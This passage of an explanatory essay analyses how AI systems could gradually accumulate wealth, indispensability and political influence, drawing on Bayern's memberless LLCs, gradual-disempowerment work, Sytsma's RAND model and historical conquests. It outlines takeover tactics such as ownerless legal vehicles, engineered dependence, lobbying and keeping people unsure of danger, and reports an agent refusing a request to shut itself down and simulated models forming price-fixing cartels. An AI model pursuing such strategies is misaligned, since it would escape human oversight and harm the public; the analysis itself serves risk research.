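An AI can't own a bank account or sign a lease in its own name because the law does not treat it as a person, so people usually own everything instead. Andon Labs signed the lease for Luna's shop, obtained the permits and employs the staff with guaranteed pay. It owns the business, while Luna makes the decisions. A misaligned AI could do a great deal under such an arrangement if its owner was content with the profits and did not look closely at the decisions.

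The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that the owner may be unnecessary. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose owners, known as members, set most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. In Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, he proposed an LLC with no members as a legal home for software that does business on its own account. It would work roughly like this:

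1. A person forms an LLC.
2. The person writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person withdraws, leaving a company with property, contracts and no members.

The program still isn't a legal person. But Bayern (2016) points out in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* that a legally enforceable agreement can give legal effect to an algorithm's output. A contract that requires a payment when a program prints "pay" has the same form as existing contracts that require one when an index falls below a certain figure.

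Some LLC statutes may not let a company continue without members, so Bayern also proposed a version with two companies. The founder makes each company a member of the other and then leaves both, so each still has a member but no human belongs to either. Critics have disputed whether the memberless company is viable, though at least one accepts that software could effectively control an LLC through some arrangement of this kind.

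In a later essay, Bayern (2019) considered whether a human member would make much difference. He doubted that an LLC with no members differed meaningfully from one with thousands who can act only unanimously, since nobody could direct either in practice. He also noted that one permissive jurisdiction would probably be enough for such companies to operate in others, because under the internal affairs doctrine a company's home jurisdiction governs its internal organisation. He thought that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent them. *Algorithmic Entities* (2021) accepts much of this and argues that legal entities without human controllers greatly increase the threat from AI. It cites online businesses that already take payment in digital currency and hire people for whatever has to happen offline.

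This argument rests on the wording of statutes, which a judge could read differently. Banks are also an obstacle, because they generally have to identify the people who own or control an account. Legislators could close the loophole, or take up proposals to grant or deny AI systems property rights outright. But an AI that wanted to control assets might never need Bayern's technique. A human owner who liked the returns could give it the use of a bank account, sign documents for it and represent it to others, without any court having to rule on its legal status.

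### Reinvesting

An AI that earns money and keeps control of it still starts small. Suppose that AI systems with unintended goals together control 0.01% of the world's wealth. If that wealth comes to about $500 trillion, their part is $50 billion. A share can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%, so it is easier to follow the odds:

odds = share ÷ (1 − share) = AI-controlled wealth ÷ everyone else's wealth

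If the odds (the share divided by the remainder) double every D months, growing from a share of 0.01% to 1% takes about 6.7 doublings, because the odds rise about 101-fold, from about 0.0001 to 0.0101. Growing from 1% to 25% takes only about 5 more, because the odds rise another 33-fold, to one third. Those 5 doublings add 24 percentage points to the share, while the first 6.7 add less than one. Reaching half takes another 1.6 doublings.

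| Time for the odds to double | From 0.01% to 1% | From 1% to 25% | From 25% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 2.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 12 months | 6.7 years | 5.0 years | 1.6 years |
| 24 months | 13.3 years | 10.1 years | 3.2 years |
| 10.5 years | 70 years | 53 years | 17 years |

The timeline depends mainly on D. The last row describes an AI that invests very well, earning 10% a year and reinvesting all of it while everyone else's wealth grows by 3%. Its odds double every 10.5 years, so it needs more than a century to reach 25%. If its owners take half the profits, its wealth grows by 5% a year and the doubling time rises to 36 years. For the odds to double every year, AI-controlled wealth would have to grow by 106% a year while the rest grew by 3%. AI-run businesses are also still far smaller than the $50 billion at which the table starts. A shop with Luna's $100,000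 would have to double about nineteen times, relative to the rest of the world, to reach that amount.

Ordinary profit is therefore a slow route to takeover, and delegation could be much faster. When a pension fund lets an AI choose its investments, AI-controlled wealth grows by the size of the fund, even though the AI has earned nothing. Competition could put strong pressure on companies to delegate in this way. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and resources, so companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't.

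Delegated money is easy to take back, since the pension fund's trustees can reverse their decision at their next meeting. Dividends and taxes also slow accumulation, and large investors find it harder to beat the market than small ones because their own trades move prices. The doubling time might rise as the share grows, or it might fall if a lead made further gains easier, which RAND's 2026 model of feedback thresholds examines.

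### Becoming hard to replace

Wealth is a poor measure of an AI's hold on a society because it doesn't show how hard the AI would be to remove. An AI that ran the payroll for half the employers in a country might own almost nothing, but nobody could safely remove it in the week before payday, whereas one that managed 1% of the world's shares could lose control of them as soon as the investors moved their money.

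Economists call this kind of attachment lock-in. Jedlička explains that it often arises because people have already paid for a system, built their routines around it and agreed to use the same one as everybody else, and has little to do with which technology is better. He gives the example of railway gauges. Britain settled its dispute over track width with the Gauge Act of 1846, and in the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War sped up the adoption of a common gauge in place of more than twenty. But lock-in has limits, since a railway company with the wrong gauge could still replace its track.

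Replacing an AI could be harder, because too few people may still have the skills to do its work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment". If payroll clerks expect a machine to take their jobs in five years, few young people will train as payroll clerks, and employers won't pay for the training. Human skill then starts to decline before the machine has been shown to do the job well. An AI system can also be copied for the cost of the computing power, whereas a new clerk takes years to train. A government that wanted people to do the work again would first have to find teachers to train them.

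An AI might become indispensable without doing anything to bring it about. An AI that wanted this could speed it up, for example by offering low prices to customers who closed their own payroll departments. The wholesale discounts in Andon Labs' simulations were a crude version of this tactic.

Several ordinary precautions would make dependence less likely. An employer can use two suppliers, insist on data formats that a rival's system can read, and have some staff do the work by hand often enough to stay good at it. Competition authorities can block mergers. But the employer's precautions cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so an employer who drops them can undercut competitors who keep them.

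### Shaping the rules

If half of a country's employers depend on a company for payroll, that company will hear about government plans to regulate payroll, and someone will probably ask for its advice. The company's AI could draft that advice, choose which politicians' districts get new data centres, and pay human lobbyists who don't know anything is wrong. All of this is legal or close to it in many countries, and large companies already do it.

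Kulveit and colleagues describe the result as a loop in which companies use economic power to influence policy and public opinion, and the friendlier policy then brings them more economic power. They also argue that governments have historically needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and extend their political rights. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to keep its citizens content. It would also be reluctant to tax or close the businesses that funded it.

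The AI would have human allies. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", such as entrepreneurs, employees of AI companies and suppliers, whose livelihoods depend on AI's continued growth and who defend it in politics. They need not know or care what the AI's goals are. The usual historical comparison for a business that acquires public powers is the English East India Company, which went to Bengal to trade and ended up collecting taxes there.

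The main obstacle to turning wealth into political power is that governments don't distribute votes in proportion to wealth. Rules on campaign spending and disclosure also help if officials enforce them. An AI that shaped the rules in one country or bloc would still face regulators elsewhere. Jedlička points out that the United States, the European Union and China regulate AI through very different institutions, so the methods that win over a legislature in Washington may fail in Brussels or Beijing.

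### When removal costs too much

At the last step, people know or suspect that the AI is dangerous but leave it in place. Suppose a government learns that the AI running its payroll has its own goals. Removing it would leave millions of people without wages for a month, followed by strikes, unpaid rents and bank failures. The harm from leaving it in place is uncertain and in the future. A minister facing an election in the spring can easily decide to wait for better evidence, and by the time it arrives, removing the AI will be more disruptive.

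The point of no return comes when removing the AI would destroy the society that attempted it, or when the AI can prevent the attempt. Until then, a government may be unwilling to accept the terrible but survivable damage of removing the AI, but it is still able to act. People may also accept more damage than a cautious minister expects. In 2020, many governments shut down large parts of their economies within weeks because they believed COVID-19 was a real danger. An AI would therefore benefit from keeping people unsure whether it is dangerous.

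It is uncertain whether an AI would resist removal. Lichtenberg reports that journalists at *Fortune* asked a purchasing agent called Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. It had also refused to act on a forged letter that claimed to come from the conference hotel. An agent that shuts down whenever a customer asks would be useless, so the refusal is weak evidence of self-preservation. A better test would be whether the agent obeys the same request from its actual owner.

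The easiest defence is to start removing an AI system early and to do it in stages. Each month, a government could move one region's payroll to another provider and fix whatever breaks before moving the next. This works only while another provider is available.

### Accumulation that nobody plans

The scenarios so far involve an AI that pursues a goal. Much of the literature describes a loss of control in which no AI does this, and the two are easy to confuse because their early stages look the same.

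Paul Christiano described both kinds in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first half, people train AI systems to hit targets that are easy to measure, such as lower reported crime, when they actually want less crime. As the systems become very good at this and take over more of the economy and government, the reported numbers improve while the things people cared about get worse, and human reasoning gradually loses its ability to compete with systems that optimise for the numbers. In the second half, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake, because looking helpful is a good way to gain it. They behave well while they are weak. Then a war or natural disaster puts society under stress, a few systems fail, and the others find that they gain more by grabbing power than by continuing to cooperate. Only the second half describes takeover by misaligned AI as defined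 at the outset, though the events in the first half would make such a takeover easier.

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument closer to the first half of Christiano's. They say that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company, and because these systems need people to function. In the United States, workers have long received about 60% of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Workers spend their wages as customers, so businesses have to make what workers want. If AI does the work, businesses no longer depend on people in this way. Strikes lose their force, household spending shrinks, and a growing part of the economy produces things for AI systems and the companies that run them.

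AI systems could gradually disempower people even if each system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues consider it insufficient to align AI systems with their designers' intentions. They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer but have less and less say in what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the world looks wealthy.

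In Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, damage accumulates. A series of AI-related harms, none of them catastrophic, weakens institutions until a modest shock makes them collapse together. The harms in her main scenario include manipulation by AI assistants, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights. A banking failure that a healthy society would recover from within a year could then cause a collapse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) groups her hypothesis with gradual disempowerment as unintentional risks that arise from many AI systems together. That grouping may be reasonable for preventing harm, although only her hypothesis ends in collapse.

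An audit for hidden goals could catch an AI that was accumulating assets and positions on purpose, but it would find nothing in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, where the AIs have no hidden goals. Deliberate accumulation and unplanned delegation can also combine. Unplanned delegation gives AI systems assets and institutional positions for ordinary commercial reasons. If even a few of those systems have goals of their own, they already hold most of what they need to pursue them.

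### Owners, rivals and resistance

The simplest objection to the idea that an AI can become rich just by being good at business is that the profits belong to its owners. If Luna's shop ever makes money, Andon Labs will get the money and can still dismiss Luna. The objection is strong, but it weakens once the business is large and has many owners. Shareholders in big companies already leave most decisions to managers and rarely interfere while returns are good. The AI needs control over what the company does next, and it can have that while the owners receive a dividend every year. Owners who are being paid also have less reason than anyone to investigate what the AI is doing.

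Some owners would keep real control. Where they did, the growth of AI would concentrate power in a few people, which might be very bad for everyone else but would not be an AI takeover.

Competing AI systems might also fail to keep one another in check. Andon Labs' simulations offer mixed evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, as members of human cartels often do, but Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. Competition also limits only what each system can gain at the others' expense. If ten AI-run payroll companies compete fiercely and together drive out human clerks, no single AI dominates, but people depend on AI as much as they would under a monopoly. They would be somewhat safer because they could replace a misbehaving system with a rival, unless the rivals shared its faults. Shared faults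 are fairly likely, since many companies may build on the same few models.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, has argued that a peaceful shift of wealth to AI systems need not be a catastrophe. If the world economy grew tenfold while people's share of it fell from all to a fifth, people would still have twice as much as before. An AI that profits from trade also has something to lose by turning to violence. And people might freely choose to hand over work they dislike, which would not be a takeover if they could change their minds.

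A transfer of wealth to AI is not always a defeat for people, but the argument for this relies on their property staying secure. People who own a fifth of the economy and do almost none of its work depend on courts, police forces and registries to protect what they have. If AI systems run those institutions too, the protection lasts only as long as the systems have a reason to provide it. Even people who become twice as rich can afford less land and energy if AI companies have bid up the prices by a factor of five. Whether a peaceful shift goes well therefore depends on the AI systems' goals and on whether people can still reverse it, which are the same questions that a violent takeover raises.

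Jedlička thinks the shift is unlikely to be so peaceful. He objects that the gradual scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only reinforcing feedback and leave out opposing feedback, such as resistance to new technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the American screenwriters' union went on strike and demanded protection from AI. More recent protests include hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage AI models by poisoning their training data. He adds that AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. In the doubling example, resistance would lengthen D, and enough of it would make the share fall.

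Kulveit and colleagues anticipated that people would notice, but they argue that the pressures on each part of society spill over into the others. For example, people might try to protect their jobs through politics, but the companies that gain from replacing them would be spending their growing wealth on politics too. Resistance also has a mixed record in Jedlička's own cases. He concedes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also counts lock-in among the mechanisms that could change the course of events, but lock-in tends to protect whatever is already in place.

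His point about regional differences is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent disempowerment, which would probably have to be global to be permanent. A country that kept its human accountants, engineers and tax inspectors might grow more slowly than its neighbours for decades. But if the neighbours decided to remove their AI systems, that country would have people who could show them how to do the work.

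## When an economic lead becomes irreversible

A country that grows more slowly than its neighbours for decades may end up too poor to resist them, even if its people have kept their skills. The neighbours' lead fades if the slower country can copy their technology, but it keeps growing if they can spend their extra income on widening it.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the difference mathematically. Tobias Sytsma wrote the report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, with competition between countries in mind. He defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a situation in which feedback within the economy makes an initial lead self-reinforcing. Unless there is a large outside shock, the follower then has no feasible policy that would restore the balance in time to matter.

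A DSA depends on how large an advantage is, while a DEA depends on whether the advantage will keep growing. A leader with 10% more income than its rival has a DEA if that lead will grow to 50% and then 500%, but a leader with ten times its rival's income doesn't have one if the gap is closing. A DSA can produce a DEA, but a DEA can also arise without a DSA.

A DEA also doesn't mean the leader could force anyone to obey. Sytsma leaves open whether an income gap would turn into military or political power, and a country with a hundredth of its rival's income might still have nuclear weapons. He is not entirely consistent about whether the lead is permanent. His preface calls falling behind "essentially permanent", but his conclusion allows that conditions can shift and rivals can sometimes contest the lead.

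### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks how far apart they are in three respects:

- Δx is the technology gap, meaning the difference in how productive each economy's technology makes a unit of labour, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- Δz is the deployment gap, meaning the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses.
- Δh is the hardware gap, meaning the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity that each has for running AI.

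Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between leader and follower. Zero means parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, 1.61 means five times and 4.61 means a hundred times. The gaps change over time as follows:

rate of change of Δx = φ + λx·Δx + β·(the smaller of Δz and Δh)

rate of change of Δz = ξ + ρ·Δx + λz·Δz − τ·(the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

rate of change of Δh = ψ + μ·Δy + λh·Δh

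| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | The effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying closes it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap fades | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap fades | −0.37 to −0.10 |
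| β | How much the leader improves its technology by using AI at scale | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases the use of AI | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income increases hardware | 0.003 to 0.10 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |

The income gap, Δy, combines the others:

Δy = α·Δκ + (1 − α)·(Δx + Δz)

Here Δκ is the gap in ordinary capital per person, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. If capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both economies, the formula reduces to Δy = Δx + Δz. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz.

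If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects technology, the follower closes half of the gap (in logs) in about five years. Kokotajlo's point about public research also concerns λx, which is lower when rivals can use more of the leader's discoveries.

The hardware terms matter when a leader wants to use more AI than it can run. For example, it might want an AI in every hospital but have enough chips for only a third of them. It then learns only from the hospitals where an AI is working, so the technology equation uses the smaller of the two gaps.

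### The two thresholds

After the head start ends, the lead either fades or grows. If λx is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. More surprisingly, he finds that the overall lead can grow even when λx is negative, meaning that rivals are copying the technology and would otherwise catch up.

When hardware is plentiful, this happens if

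βρ > λxλz

Better technology leads to more use of AI (ρ), and the leader learns from that use how to improve the technology (β). Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The technology and deployment gaps also fade, which works against the loop. The rates at which they fade are both negative, so the product of the two rates is positive.

The formula comes from finding when the gaps stay constant. Learning has to replace exactly what copying takes away, so β·Δz = −λx·Δx. Better technology has to replace the deployment lead that fades, so ρ·Δx = −λz·Δz. Multiplying the two equations and cancelling the gaps gives βρ = λxλz. The lead grows when βρ is greater than λxλz.

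When hardware is scarce, wanting to use more AI makes no difference, because the leader can't run it. The lead then grows through spending on hardware. Extra income pays for more chips, which allow the leader to run more AI, and the experience improves its technology and raises its income again. With capital that adjusts quickly, the condition is

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This formula follows from the same reasoning, with an extra μ on the right because hardware raises income directly and some of that income buys more hardware. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat. A shortage that slows the leader can also protect it if the leader can afford to expand faster than its rival.

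If capital adjusts slowly, the condition for the scarce-hardware case is more complicated, but the loop is the same. If hardware is plentiful, slow adjustment delays the income gap but cannot prevent it.

### Trying the thresholds on Sytsma's scenarios

Sytsma illustrates the model with several invented scenarios. In the three below, all the gaps would fade at the same rate if left alone.

| Scenario | λx, λz and λh | β | ρ | μ | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
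|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | −0.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 |
| Stable gap | −0.15 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.010 < 0.015 |
| Scaling wall | −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 |

The "development flywheel" values exceed both thresholds, so the lead grows whether or not chips are scarce, but it grows much more slowly when they are. If capital adjusts quickly, the equations imply that the log gap eventually doubles about once a year with plentiful hardware and every four and a half years with scarce hardware. The slower figure is probably more relevant, because Sytsma finds that a growing lead usually runs into a hardware shortage.

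The "stable gap" values exceed the threshold for plentiful hardware but not the one for scarce hardware, so the shortage keeps the lead from growing. But under the same equations, the log gap takes about 32 years to halve, so a leader in the first year would still be comfortably ahead in the twentieth. If the leader found a way around its hardware shortage, the gap would start to grow again.

In the "scaling wall" scenario, AI progress stalls and the lead disappears under either condition. Sytsma also includes an intelligence explosion scenario with λx at 0.1. Its value for μ is 0.15, higher than any in his simulations, so the scenario is not typical of them. He varied the main values in each scenario by 20% in either direction, and almost all the variants had the same kind of outcome.

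### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the real values of β, ρ or most of the other symbols, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the symbol table. Each run covered twenty years, with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and capital that adjusted either quickly or slowly.

About 21% of the runs converged, meaning that the lead eventually fades. In about 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, and the remaining 28% diverged without reaching that gap. To open a hundredfold gap from parity in twenty years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

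Lengthening the head start from three months to twenty-four raised the share of runs with the hundredfold gap from about 42% to 60%, but hardly changed how many runs converged.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx and so involved an intelligence explosion. Another 80 reached it through reinvestment in hardware, and only 2 through the development flywheel. In a blog summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to reach the gap at about 10 years with an explosion and about 14.5 years without one. A few runs with an explosion took only three years.

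These percentages, including the finding that four runs in five diverge, depend largely on the range Sytsma chose for λx. He drew it uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. In those runs, he assumed from the start that a technology lead reinforces itself, and with his other ranges, that assumption guarantees that the model diverges.

Separating the two groups is more informative. About 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5–6% of the runs with a negative one. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance of self-reinforcing technology would get an overall figure of about 20% from the same simulations, instead of 51%.

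Sytsma found that lowering capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 changed the proportion of runs ending in a DEA by less than one percentage point, and that lowering the threshold from a hundredfold to fiftyfold changed it by about one point. He doesn't report testing a narrower range of λx, which would matter far more.

The word "divergent" also covers some runs with modest gaps. In the 28% of runs that diverged without reaching a hundredfold gap, the leader's income after twenty years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. These gaps were growing, but few people would call a 30% difference decisive. Sytsma's definition requires that the follower has no feasible way to recover, whereas his classification of the runs tests only whether the equations make the gap grow.

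### Does a technology lead reinforce itself?

Sytsma based the top of his range for λx on a rough calculation. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logs. He supposed that automated research would make this four times as fast, that half of software progress would matter for the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader:

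0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounded this down to 0.5. The half has some support in studies of past AI progress, but the quarter is a guess. The calculation also gives the speed at which the leader pulls ahead, whereas λx is that speed divided by the size of the existing lead. The two are equal only when Δx is 1, which is a lead of about 2.7 times. For larger leads, the gap grows faster in the model than the calculation supports.

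In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence about whether AI progress currently speeds itself up. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. AI progress would accelerate without more researchers or computing power if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for this gain is 9% since coding agents arrived. The figure seems to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

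Crossing 15% would not by itself make λx positive. If the follower copies the leader's improvements quickly, both can accelerate while the gap between them shrinks. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that starts six months behind, and the time it takes to catch up likewise depends on how fast technology spreads.

The wider economy could help push growth over the threshold. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In one simulation, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. This is compatible with the estimate of 9%, because nobody has fully automated software research yet.

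Sytsma also keeps λx constant for twenty years, which is a strong assumption for a technology that changes every few months. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), strong feedback can limit itself, though even a brief period of it can leave a lasting lead. A follower might also catch up faster as the gap widens, because it would have more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that this could make the gaps very large but finite, instead of endlessly growing.

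### Acting after the gap reaches five

Sytsma next asked what a follower could do about a lead that was already large. He took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, restarted each from the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and introduced one of two policies for the remaining years.

"Full-stack denial" means tight controls on advanced chips and restrictions on the supplies needed to build more data centres. "Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and rules on government purchasing. The table shows how often each prevented the hundredfold gap by year 20.

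| Policy | Type of run | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Intelligence explosion | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Full-stack denial | No explosion | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Intelligence explosion | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | No explosion | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |

Strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the runs without an explosion but only 11.5% of the runs with one. Where it failed, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without an explosion and 1.3 years with one.

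Sytsma's simulations leave open whether a stronger policy could stop an intelligence explosion once the leader is five times richer, because he tested a policy that slows the leader's research slightly, not one that shuts down its data centres. Even the strong version of denial lowers λx by only 0.06. If λx was 0.30, it falls to 0.24, and the lead keeps reinforcing itself. Of all the positive values that Sytsma allowed, only the lowest 12% would become negative.

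The 92.8% success rate could change if the ranges did, because it comes from runs under uncommon conditions, in which the lead reached a hundredfold without an explosion. There were about 82 of these runs, or apparently 83, which fits the percentages in the table better, and the random error is only a few percentage points. The result also fits poorly with the definition of a DEA. If the follower can usually prevent the extreme gap even when it is five times poorer, its position isn't hopeless, although preventing a hundredfold gap is less than restoring the balance.

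Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with an explosion, where strong denial succeeded about 25% of the time if the follower acted early. It fits the runs without one less well, because strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

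Sytsma's follower is a single economy, but anyone trying to rule the world this way has to outgrow the rest of the world. Tom Davidson considers whether a country could do this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative.

Today, economies of different sizes can grow at the same percentage rate for decades, so their relative sizes stay the same. Davidson thinks this could change once AI and robots can do all work, because an economy could then use its output to make more workers, and its growth rate would rise as it got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth this much.

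If he is right, a lead in size would grow by itself. In the simplest version of his model, an economy's percentage growth rate is proportional to its output. Suppose two economies follow this rule, with starting outputs of 60 and 40, and don't trade or share technology. By the time the smaller one has doubled to 80, the larger one has quadrupled to 240, and its share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 75%.

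The leader would first need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain greatly increased its share during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Together, the United States and its allies already have more than half.

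Davidson thinks technological diffusion is the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Companies in the leading country would want to sell AI services abroad, and foreign factories would use them to make robots and other new machines. A government could ban these sales, but it would have to give up a great deal of income and coordinate its companies closely. He therefore thinks a country could outgrow the world only if it made a serious effort to stop its technology from spreading.

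A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AIs had replaced human researchers, because no human would know the important secrets and foreign governments would have nobody to recruit. This would slow copying by spies, but anyone could still buy a robot and take it apart.

Davidson also considers a single company, which resembles an AI seeking power more closely than a country does. A company could more easily stop its technology from spreading than a country could, because it wouldn't have to control competing firms. It would first need a monopoly on advanced AI. Before losing that monopoly, it would have to build more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the roughly $400 trillion that Davidson estimates the rest of the world owns.

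If the company started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson thought that doubling would take about a year just after AI reached human level. At that pace, the company would need more than eight years. He later added that doubling could be faster after a rapid burst of AI progress. He considers the company's success unlikely but "strikingly plausible".

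### Putting an AI in the leader's place

Sytsma assumes that AI systems do what their operators intend, so humans control both of his economies throughout, and neither argument is about an AI takeover. A DEA could still make a takeover easier. If one country outgrew all the others and then lost control of its AI, no other country would be strong enough to help.

For a takeover by gradual accumulation, the AI would have to be the leader and humanity the follower. Some of Sytsma's reasoning still applies in this case. The size of the AI's income would matter less than whether it grew by itself. If AI systems could spend their profits on data centres that earned more profits, the hardware loop would work much as it does between countries.

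The forces that help a lagging country catch up apply less easily to people competing with AI. A country that is behind in AI can copy the leader's model or use more AI of its own. People can do the same, but this gives them more AI without increasing human ability, and a copied model keeps any unintended goals the original had. Catching up this way helps people only if they can trust the new systems.

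People and AI would also share one economy, whereas Sytsma models two economies with no explicit trade between them. People could therefore do much more than lower λx by 0.06, because they could switch off machines they own. But switching off an AI that ran the payroll would stop people's wages, whereas Sytsma's denial policy has no downside for the follower.

The assumption that AI can replace all human labour also matters more between AI and humanity than between two countries. Between countries, it mainly affects how quickly a difference in AI use becomes a difference in income, and Sytsma shows that a DEA remains possible even if AI replaces people only partly. But if an AI can do all the work, including repairs, it no longer needs people, and they can't restrain it by refusing to help.

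*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this dependence with two populations, humans and AI systems. Related AI systems share software and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable many at once. People then decide which ones to restore. If they mostly restore the systems that have helped them, helpful systems can spread even though helping takes resources those systems could have used to copy themselves.

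This works only if people can tell which systems are helpful and the systems can't easily restore themselves. A few people may also bear the effort of telling them apart while everyone benefits, so they may stop. Still, as long as the AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population weakens them too. Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, they can't drive the human population to zero. Once they can grow without human help, that protection disappears, and human decline can cause further decline.

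None of Sytsma's figures applies to this situation. There is no reason to think an AI would become impossible to remove when it had five or a hundred times humanity's income. An AI with a hundred times our income that still needed human technicians might be easier to stop than a much poorer one that could repair its own data centres and make its own chips.

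## Conquest by small forces: Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean ports

Income is also a poor guide to who wins a war. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, he had about 500 men and was defying his own superiors. The Aztec empire had several million people, including more than 200,000 in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Two years later, Cortés ruled the empire.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, uses the conquests of Mexico, Peru and Indian Ocean ports to argue that a small group with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning can sometimes seize power over a far larger society. This can happen even when the group starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, knows very little about the place it is attacking, and fights internally throughout.

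Kokotajlo was answering the view that a conqueror must first become more powerful than the rest of the world. On this view, an AI that starts in a laboratory with almost nothing would need either godlike technology or a long period of growing faster than everyone else. Christiano reasons this way when he compares a very productive team with the world's armed forces. Kokotajlo calls one version "the China argument": China is far more capable than any single person and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than the most capable human.

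Kokotajlo is not a historian, and he based the essay on Wikipedia articles. He later read three long histories and decided that his original claims were correct. Historians support most of the outline.

### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés stopped several times along the Yucatán coast, landed as near to Tenochtitlan as he could, and destroyed his ships to make mutiny or retreat harder. The University of Texas (2024) puts the army that marched inland at about 600 soldiers, slightly more than Kokotajlo's figure. Many indigenous people went with them, some as allies against the Aztecs and others because the Spaniards forced them.

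The emperor, Moctezuma, welcomed them into the city, but Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him. Then a second Spanish force, twice the size of the first, arrived to arrest Cortés. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, surprised the newcomers near the coast and absorbed the survivors into his army. While he was away, his men in the capital massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. In July 1520 the Spaniards fought their way out overnight with heavy losses. Kokotajlo writes that they murdered Moctezuma before leaving, though a Macmillan world history textbook leaves open who killed him.

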